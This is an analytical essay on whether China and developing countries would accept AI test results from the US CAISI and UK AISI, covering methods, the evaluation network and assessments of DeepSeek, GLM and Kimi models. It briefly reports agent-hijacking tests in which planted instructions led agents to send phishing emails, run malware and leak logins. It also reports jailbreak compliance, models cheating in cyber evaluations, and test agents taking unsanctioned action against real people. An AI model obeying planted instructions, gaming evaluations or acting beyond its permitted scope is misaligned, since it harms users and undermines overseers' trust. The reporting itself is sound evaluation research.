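# Whether China and the Global South would accept AI evaluations from Western government institutes

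## Who tests advanced AI for governments, and what accepting their results would mean

Since November 2023, several governments have set up public institutes to study the most advanced AI models and test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical weapon. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lead the official testing. They test American models by arrangement with the companies, often before release, and they also test Chinese models. China and most countries in the Global South, a common but contested name for developing countries, take no part in their work.

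Any international agreement on AI risks would need a shared account of what AI models can do. At present, much of that account would have to come from the US and British governments, and it is unclear whether China, Brazil or India would accept it. The answer depends a good deal on what a test result is and what accepting it means.

### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. Those conditions can strongly affect the result. In July 2026, the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model had to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It had ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write.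 *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that the model completed the attack once and reached step 17 on average.

Kimi K3 can sometimes take over a small, badly defended network. If its true success rate were one in ten, a tester who could afford only one attempt would have a 90% chance of seeing it fail, and might well report that it can't take over such a network. Even ten attempts would all fail about a third of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

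Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and effort to bring out a model's full ability. It includes choosing a token budget and deciding how to handle safeguards. In *Updates on AISI's work*, UK AISI reports that raising the usual caps on computing changes a model's measured capability and how fast the whole field appears to move. For the American models in the Kimi K3 comparison, the testers switched off the protections that make the public versions refuse dangerous requests. That is the right choice for measuring what a model could do for someone who got round the protections, but the wrong one for measuring what a customer in Lagos can get out of it today.

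The result of a test also depends on how it is graded. The most cyber-capable American models beat Kimi K3 by 28.5 steps to 17, which is less than double. But the two best closed models completed six and seven attacks out of ten, while Kimi K3 completed one. Both counts are honest, but they give very different impressions of the gap. Graders can also credit a model with skill it doesn't have if it cheats. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Grading is also difficult for AI agents, which carry out a chain of actions on their own. In the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, gave the example of an agent that books the correct flight but makes a serious mistake on the way, which a check of the final booking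 would miss.

A model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in another language, so a refusal rate from English prompts is weak evidence of how often the model would refuse in Swahili or Hindi.

An evaluation result reflects the tester's choices as well as the model, and two competent testers can choose differently. A foreign government that accepts the result also accepts those choices.

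### CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a 2023 Biden-era executive order, according to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its name dropped the word "safety" in June 2025, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new body as "pro-innovation, pro-science". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because of an order, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, that federal agencies write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Most of the literature still calls it CAISI.

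According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for national security risks, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It assesses the systems of "adversary" countries for capability, security holes and malign influence. It is also meant to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and to help ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". It works closely with the security services. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the centre leads a testing group that includes experts from the Defense Department and the National Security Agency.

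CAISI receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His replacement resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been standing in. In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarised in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November the Associated Press reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

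CAISI was still publishing some research after June, although the Associated Press also wrote that it had stopped. NIST's list of the centre's publications has items from that period on three Chinese models: Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Kimi K3. If the reports of a pause are right, the pause seems to apply only to what CAISI publishes about American models.

Meanwhile, the national security agencies have gained influence. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them. It also directs those agencies to write the framework for judging the risks (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026). The White House said on 3 August that the framework was finished, but it disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary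 AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). In September, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

UK AISI is in a stronger position than its US counterpart. It has a larger budget and publishes a great deal, including test results, methods, and Inspect, the open-source software it uses to run evaluations. American companies give it access by agreement, and it has described voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI. It and its US counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. This was a serious lapse, but the institute's willingness to report it gives outsiders some reason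 to trust its other reports.

An international body with no laboratory of its own could do without these two institutes for some models by hiring a university to test them. This is possible with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run and test them without asking. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight. CAISI tested one, Kimi K2 Thinking, in the month of its release (*CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*). When the institutes tested Kimi K3, Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and because of the way the company hosted the model, they could run only some of their tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability therefore rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than their other estimates.

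The strongest American models are closed, so an outsider can test only the version on public sale, with its safeguards on. CAISI and UK AISI have the developers' consent, access to versions without the safeguards, and a few years of experience. A UN panel that wanted to know what an unreleased American model can do would have to negotiate the same access from scratch, rely on the company's claims, or use the institutes' results.

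Western institutes can examine Chinese open-weight models without needing China's approval, but Chinese institutions have no comparable access to closed American models.

### The Network

The institutes belong to an international network that began with a statement of intent at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The founders did not run an open admissions process. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement and looked like candidates, but in September 2024 two US cabinet secretaries announced that the last place would go to Kenya. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recounts this history in *The AI Safety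 Institute International Network* (2024) and lists the chance to extend American leadership in AI governance as one of the network's benefits.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Britain became its coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The latest meeting was in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, and coincided with the Network's first guidance document. The guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, keep results comparable, improve elicitation step by step and keep proper logs, as UK AISI describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

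The Network writes guidance for evaluators, and its members have run some joint tests, but it does not certify models and its guidance is not binding. Its members have agreed on sensible points, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out in February 2026. They include a stated purpose for every test, methods that others can repeat, honest estimates of uncertainty, and attention to different languages and cultures. The members also accept that a test may measure either a model's best possible performance or its performance in expected use. A defence ministry probably wants the first, while a health ministry thinking of buying a chatbot wants the second.

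How much evaluators should disclose was still an open question in February. Canada's institute has since argued for maximum transparency, except for material that could help an attacker, such as test questions on chemical, biological or cyber weapons. These exceptions seem reasonable, but they mean that outside governments are least able to check the findings that matter most to international security.

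The Network's membership has not changed in two years, and UK AISI still listed the same ten members in November 2026. Kenya is the only African member and the only one that is not a high-income economy. No member is from Latin America. China, India and Brazil are absent, although the Network planned a meeting around India's AI summit in February 2026. China has meanwhile set up its own counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), and an intergovernmental body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine states signed WAICO's founding agreement in July 2026.

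Members describe the Network differently. The British account is about shared science and public trust. On the American side, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI as the founder and says it participates to advance practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It would be difficult to invite China to join on those terms.

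### Four degrees of acceptance

A government can accept a foreign test result in at least four senses, and people who argue about whether China "would accept" Western evaluations often mean different ones.

| Degree | What the state does | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Not disputing | Lets a published result stand | Officials who comment on the result argue over details, if at all, and do not call it false |
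| Using | Relies on the result in its own decisions | A procurement rule, regulator's notice or official risk assessment cites it |
| Giving access | Lets the foreign institute test models from its own developers | A signed agreement, and a model in the tester's hands before release or without its safeguards |
| Treating as binding | Agrees in advance that a result will trigger duties | A law or treaty with that trigger, and a case in which the state complied at some cost |

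The first sign is the weakest, because a ministry that says nothing about a report may agree with it or may never have read it. Silence is better evidence if officials had an obvious occasion to object and did not.

Use of evaluation results is easier to see, and the United States already has a small example. CAISI has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support evaluation during procurement. Brazil or Kenya would be doing something similar across a border if it wrote a UK AISI result into a purchasing rule. For most developing countries, this is the degree of acceptance that matters. They have no frontier developer whose models a foreign institute might ask to inspect, but they must decide which systems to buy and which to keep out of a hospital or a power grid.

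To accept Western testing by granting access, a Chinese developer would have to offer something it hasn't already published, such as an unreleased model or a look at its safeguards. When Moonshot or Z.ai publishes a model's parameters, CAISI can test the model the same day, but the company published them for the whole world and for its own commercial reasons, and publishing them doesn't mean anyone in China has agreed to a CAISI test. The clearest existing case across a border is the access Anthropic and OpenAI have given UK AISI, and they are private companies dealing with a close ally of the United States.

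No state appears to have bound itself to a foreign institute's AI tests, and the United States has not even bound itself to those of its own institute, CAISI. CAISI's agreements with developers and the White House framework are both voluntary. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by Transformer, argues that the American vetting regime has little influence over real outcomes. Demanding that China treat CAISI's findings as binding would go well beyond anything Washington asks of American companies.

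Governments may not move through these degrees of acceptance in order. China could quietly use CAISI's findings about American models, for example in its own defence planning, while publicly disputing the findings about Chinese ones. A small state might sign a treaty that binds it to test results it has never had occasion to use.

### Credibility and legitimacy

A state may reject a result because it thinks the result is wrong, which is a failure of credibility, or because it thinks the tester had no right to make the judgement, which is a failure of legitimacy.

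In 2003, David Cash, William Clark and colleagues drew this distinction in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, which examined why some scientific advice on environment and development leads to action and some doesn't. They found that advice has to be credible, legitimate and salient. Credible advice rests on technically sound evidence and arguments. Advice is legitimate when the people it affects see the process as unbiased, respectful of their differing values and fair to their interests. Salient advice answers a question the decision-maker has. They also found that efforts to raise one of these qualities often lower another.

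Scale AI and the US centre, CAISI, have built a chemistry test of 600 questions on topics that have both good and harmful uses. Scale keeps the questions secret because developers' models "overfit" to widely circulated tests, one of its executives told FedScoop in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Secrecy makes the scores more credible to anyone who trusts Scale and CAISI, but anyone who doesn't will see a test that the testers' rivals aren't allowed to inspect.

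Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane used a stronger notion of legitimacy in their 2006 paper, *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. They wrote about institutions that issue rules and use penalties or rewards to secure compliance. Such an institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it really has that right. They proposed that, to be legitimate in the normative sense, an institution must not commit serious injustices, must deliver benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and must follow its own stated goals and procedures. It must also be open enough for outsiders to contest what it does, and have the continuing consent of democratic states. The Chinese government would presumably not favor that last condition.

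The sociological sense predicts whether a government will accept a result, while the normative tests are more useful for designing an institution. CAISI currently does badly on at least one of those tests. Its director said in May 2026 that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential", but a month later political officials were reportedly deciding which of its findings the public could see. This also harms its credibility. Even if each of its reports on a Chinese model is accurate, a reader who sees only those reports will get a skewed picture.

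The Kimi K3 assessment shows that a result can be credible even if a government does not recognise the tester. One of its tests, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, and Moonshot had announced that it would publish the model's weights within days. A laboratory in Shanghai could therefore repeat the test and see whether it also gets a score of about 32%. If it did, the result would be as credible in Shanghai as in Washington, but the Chinese government could still refuse to recognise CAISI, whose mandate describes Chinese systems as an adversary's. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), a Republican senator's defence of the centre, likewise commends its public comparisons of Chinese and American models in the context of a "fight to maintain American leadership in AI".

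Conversely, a testing body could have an undisputed right to test and still get the results wrong. Suppose every member of the United Nations voted to create one, but it could afford to give Kimi K3 only a single attempt at The Last Ones. Nine times out of ten, it would wrongly report that the model cannot complete the attack.

Lower degrees of acceptance depend mainly on credibility, and higher ones on legitimacy. Kenya could write a UK AISI finding into its purchasing rules simply because it believed the finding, without accepting that Britain has any authority over what Kenya buys. But believing CAISI's findings would hardly be enough for China to give it an unreleased model from Moonshot.

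## What happened when Western institutes tested Chinese models

CAISI began publishing evaluations of Chinese models in September 2025, and UK AISI followed in July 2026. These evaluations are the best available evidence on whether China trusts Western testing. They contain specific claims about named Chinese companies. Most of the models are open-weight, so the companies and the Chinese government can check some of those claims themselves.

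### The DeepSeek study

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of seven models. Three came from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. The four American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI ran them on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some are public, and CAISI built the others privately with universities and other federal agencies.

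The American lead depended heavily on the subject. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 40%, according to figures NIST published that December. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the best American model scored 90.2% and V3.1 scored 89%.

CAISI also tested how easily an attacker could make the models act against their users. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material an AI agent will read while it works, such as an email telling it to forget its task and send out the user's passwords. CAISI had earlier run this kind of test on the American model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using an open-source framework from ETH Zurich. In the 2025 study, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. In the simulation,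 they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. CAISI's announcement includes the ratio but not the underlying rates, which could be 60% against 5% or 6% against 0.5%, so it is hard to judge how serious the risk is.

CAISI gave the models overtly malicious requests combined with a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. R1-0528 answered 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

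CAISI compared the cost of running V3.1 on 13 benchmarks with the cost of running GPT-5-mini, an American model that performed about as well. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average. The security news site iHLS points out that CAISI matched the models by performance, not size.

CAISI also asked politically sensitive questions and counted how often the answers echoed Chinese Communist Party narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many as the American ones.

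Another laboratory could at least attempt similar measurements. But CAISI's announcement also quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called the study a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". He added that the results show why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", a warning that, for readers in Indonesia or Brazil, would also apply to American models such as GPT-5. The study can't support that claim, because it covered only three models from one Chinese company.

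American politicians immediately used the study to push for restrictions on DeepSeek. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* quotes Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the study would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, and a consultant who called the Chinese models "Huawei on steroids". Anyone in Beijing who suspected that the tests were meant to keep Chinese products out of the market could have cited these remarks as evidence.

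### Criticisms of the study

The most detailed attack came from the United States. *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (Hartford, 2025) called the study a "political hit piece disguised as science". Eric Hartford makes uncensored AI models, so he has a stake in the reputation of open models. His essay is angry and sometimes wrong, but several of its technical points deserve an answer.

He objects to the choice of comparison models because CAISI did not test Llama, Mistral or Falcon, which are open-weight models from outside China, or any early American models. Without them, he argues, nobody can tell whether DeepSeek's weak safeguards are a Chinese problem or what happens when any developer publishes its weights and spends little on safety training. I think he is mostly right about this. CAISI did include one open American model, gpt-oss, but a single model is weak evidence, and the hijacking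 result compares DeepSeek with American "frontier" models. The results were also already one model behind, which CAISI could hardly have avoided. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) noted that DeepSeek released V3.2 in the week of the study.

Hartford also accuses CAISI of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends users' prompts to servers in China, and its downloadable weights, which send no data. This criticism is weaker. CAISI ran the downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. It did not claim in its announcement that the weights hide a backdoor or leak data. Lutnick's language might suggest the claim Hartford is refuting, but CAISI's findings do not. Testing the weights does have a different drawback, because DeepSeek could add filters to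 its app that the weights lack. The 94% figure may therefore not describe what an ordinary user of the app would see.

The political test is the hardest to defend as a measurement both sides could accept. Its observation seems sound, since *R1dacted* (2025), an independent study of censorship in R1, reports that the censorship persists when users run the model on their own machines. Hartford doesn't dispute the observation. He says a model trained on Chinese data will reflect Chinese perspectives, and he asks why CAISI did not test American models for American bias.

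CAISI had to decide which statements count as CCP narratives and which of those are inaccurate. Evidence can settle the accuracy of claims about some historical events, but on a territorial dispute an American agency and a Chinese one would mark different answers as correct. A test for only one government's narratives will find bias only in that direction, however carefully the testers run it.

CAISI also reports the measure in a somewhat confusing way. In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, it published a "CCP alignment score", the average share of party talking points that a model agrees with, and labelled higher scores "more censored". But a model that declines to discuss a subject is censored without endorsing any talking points. The results are still useful to countries outside the US-China dispute. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low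 in Spanish and Arabic. Contrary to what Lutnick's statement would lead readers to expect, the Spanish and Arabic scores are fairly reassuring for a ministry in Bogotá or Cairo.

CAISI does not appear to have answered Hartford. The original study did have some caveats. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the researchers attributed differences between their scores and developers' own scores partly to token budgets, agent set-ups and chance. CAISI's later reports also read quite differently.

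### The 2026 evaluations

CAISI (2026) reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. The report has no statement from a cabinet secretary and no political test. CAISI used the developer's recommended settings and first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science benchmark to check that it was running the model properly. It also reversed its earlier finding on cost, reporting that V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI would probably have left that out if it only wanted to make DeepSeek look bad.

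The main finding was that V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about eight months. To get there, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then estimates a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

When a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI converts capability into points, and every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. The closest match for V4 Pro was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

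In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. Most of this disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished software test, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June, and that it was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from the previous December. None of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks CAISI tried on it succeeded, a striking change from the DeepSeek result, and CAISI put this in the summary. The safeguards were less impressive. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to build working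 exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

CAISI also disclosed the limits of its GLM-5.2 tests. It ran the weights on its own servers and warned that tests of Z.ai's hosted service might give different results, especially on safeguards. For the mathematics tests, it used a special prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI came later that month. Besides the simulated network attack, the institutes used ExploitBench, which is built on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 never reached the highest level, full control of the target, while the leading American models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't interfere with either test.

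### Why outsiders cannot check some of the scores

In PortBench, a model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and hidden test cases determine its score. To reproduce V4 Pro's 44%, an outsider would need the agent software and token budget, which CAISI has published, and the original programs and hidden tests, which it has not. If DeepSeek built a similar benchmark and scored 60% on it, nobody could tell whether CAISI had made a mistake or DeepSeek had written easier tasks.

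Models overfit to public tests, sometimes because the answers were in their training text, so CAISI has good reason for secrecy here, as Scale AI did with its chemistry questions. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* compares public benchmarks to take-home exams, which are fairly easy to cheat on. V4 Pro came within five points of Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, but fell 16 points behind on PortBench. These results are consistent with overfitting but don't prove it, because DeepSeek's model may just be bad at porting programs.

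CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, which would have prevented it from picking the ones on which V4 Pro did worst. That is good practice, but unless CAISI published the commitment beforehand, outsiders have to trust that it did so.

A suspicious reader in Beijing might also object to how CAISI handled its private test questions. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but queried the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. The private questions it put to these closed models therefore left its machines, while Chinese developers saw none of them. Nothing suggests that either American company misused the questions, and contracts may well forbid it, but CAISI can't easily show a rival that the test was equally secret for everyone.

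ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, two of CAISI's hacking tests, are public, and GLM-5.2 trailed the leading American models on both. A Chinese laboratory could confirm its own model's scores but would have more trouble confirming the American ones. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, noted that the institutes did not name the American models that averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, and outsiders could not have tested them with their safeguards off anyway.

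Even public benchmarks leave some room for argument. CAISI's July report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points. In the joint assessment two weeks later, the same model scored 24.4%. A difference in set-up could easily explain the gap, but with this much variation, a Chinese laboratory's score of 27% would not prove that anyone had cheated.

### The British study

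In July 2026, UK AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The study tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks. It found that the two models performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. In 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

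This looks more generous to China than CAISI's eight months, but the two institutes measured different things. Where their work overlaps, they agree closely.

| Model | Tester | Ability tested | Similar American model | Gap in release dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
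| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Long simulated attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a guess in the same range. In *On Kimi K3*, he put the model at least four months behind the best closed models, and most likely six.

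The British study differs more in its presentation. It never mentions China and treats GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro as open-weight models. It describes the benefits of publishing weights before describing the risks, and uses the gap to estimate how long defenders have to prepare. The study says its results probably understate the models' abilities slightly, because the testers made no special effort to bring out their best performance. It also estimates that one long attack run cost $1.19 with V4 Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5.

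A Chinese official would find much less to object to in the British study than in CAISI's DeepSeek study, although the British numbers are hardly easier to check, because UK AISI also built its own tasks. If China accepted the British study and rejected CAISI's, that would be strong evidence that presentation and mandate matter more than method, but there is no sign that China has done either.

### How China responded

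Neither the Chinese government nor DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai appears to have responded publicly to any of these evaluations, in English or Chinese. No technical rebuttal by Chinese researchers has surfaced either.

Chinese officials' comments on a different American accusation do not fill the gap. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day, calling the charge baseless and accusing Washington of double standards, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). A Foreign Ministry spokesperson also objected to "unfounded accusations", but said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times' *US should refrain from making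 unfounded accusations against China, says FM*). Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the companies did not immediately reply to a request for comment.

These officials were responding to an accusation of theft and did not mention CAISI's scores. A government can reject the accusation and still think the scores are about right.

Shen's article in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post treated the Kimi K3 result as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese AI. A low score on a hacking test can suit China because it makes Chinese models look less threatening. Two days earlier, *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, had repeated a report by the state news agency Xinhua that other evaluations had put Kimi K3 close to the leading closed models.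 Newspapers everywhere prefer flattering results, so neither article is much evidence of whether the Chinese government trusts the testers.

China reaches the first of the four degrees of acceptance only in the weakest sense. No official has called a result false, but there is also no record of anyone asking one about a result. The September replies show that Beijing can respond within a day when reporters raise an American accusation, but not that it chose to let the evaluations stand.

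There is no public evidence that China uses the results, which would be the second degree of acceptance. No Chinese regulation or official risk assessment is known to cite a CAISI or UK AISI result. Chinese developers or security agencies may study the results privately, and they would have good reason to, because a free list of a model's weaknesses is useful regardless of who wrote it.

China has not reached the third degree, access, since CAISI only downloaded weights that were already public. Nor has China agreed to treat any result as binding. But there is no public sign that CAISI or UK AISI has asked a Chinese developer for an unreleased model, so the lack of access doesn't show that Chinese developers would refuse.

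## China's objections, and how far they hold

No Chinese official has publicly explained why China would reject a result from CAISI or UK AISI, so the likely objections have to be inferred from what Chinese leaders, scholars and companies say about AI governance in general. Few of these objections are reasons to doubt a Western score, but several are good reasons to refuse Western testers access.

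### What China says it wants

China has officially supported AI testing since at least October 2023. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), called for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". It also opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and supported UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. China still stands by the text, which it submitted to a UN commission on science and technology in November 2025 as *Contribution by China* (2025), published by UNCTAD.

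In July 2025 the World AI Conference in Shanghai issued a longer document, which the ministry published as the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Article 10, on safety, urges countries to "build a risk testing and evaluation system for AI" but does not mention foreign results. Mutual recognition, by which states accept each other's test results without repeating the tests, appears only in Article 12, on capacity building. That article encourages leading AI countries to support developing ones through measures that include joint laboratories, training programmes, shared datasets and "building mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment".

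The Chinese text, which the news site Huanqiu carried as *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025), is slightly more specific. Under it, countries would build the platforms jointly (共建), and its word for assessment (测评) also covers testing. Neither version specifies whose tests would count or who would have to recognise them.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety group, lists the platforms among the plan's safety provisions. The state newspaper China Daily treated them as a tool for capacity building, which fits the text better. Reading them as a safety provision makes the plan sound like an offer to accept other powers' results, which goes further than its wording. Concordia also points out that the conference, not the central government, issued the plan, and that nobody has publicly named a body to carry it out. But China's UN representative sent the plan to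 the Secretary-General within days (*Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General*, 2025, in Spanish), so Beijing clearly regards it as its own.

President Xi Jinping, speaking at the same conference a year later, called for better alignment of technical standards, early warning of AI risks, and measures to "forestall loss of control" (Xi 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). He wanted countries to recognise the UN's role and to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". He did not mention testing. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that the speech contained Xi's first known reference to losing control of AI specifically, though she doubts that Chinese leaders mean quite the same thing by it as Western safety researchers do.

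### Having a say in the methods

Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University, has made the clearest objection to Western methods. In May 2026 she supported exchanging model-evaluation methods with the United States, but said China would not accept risk-assessment frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US" (quoted in Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). Her center also warns against a closed system of rules set by a few countries.

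The objection is strongest where a test depends on decisions that evidence can't settle, such as which dangers to measure and how much help to an attacker is too much. If a Chinese laboratory reproduced every number in CAISI's DeepSeek study, the Chinese government could still ask why an American agency had picked the questions, especially the political ones.

For many capability tests, though, it hardly matters who wrote them. For example, an exploit either takes control of the target program or it doesn't. Some of the tools, such as ExploitBench and UK AISI's Inspect software, are also open to everyone. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, had a small influence on how an American agency tested its model, because CAISI used a prompt Z.ai supplied for the mathematics tests.

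Chinese institutions can develop evaluation methods too. By July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory had assessed 18 leading models for risks such as cyberattacks, deception and self-replication, using a framework it developed with Concordia AI. Chinese institutions also do not reject foreign science on principle. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a respected foreign policy think tank, argued that AI capabilities are advancing rapidly. It relied on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

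So the objection is weak when applied to a test score, but much stronger when applied to a threshold based on that score. Suppose governments agreed to ban the release of any model that scores above 50% on a certain hacking test. Choosing that test and the 50% limit would be partly a political decision, and China could reasonably refuse to be bound by a limit it had no part in choosing.

### Security as a pretext for containment

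Xi's complaint about national security refers to a long dispute. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with Cai, opens with the first Trump administration putting Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American technology. It then turns to the Biden administration's "small yard, high fence" policy of tight controls on a narrow set of technologies, and to reports that the second Trump administration had considered banning Chinese models outright. In June 2026 the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, published a commentary against an "AI Iron Curtain", according to the South China Morning Post.

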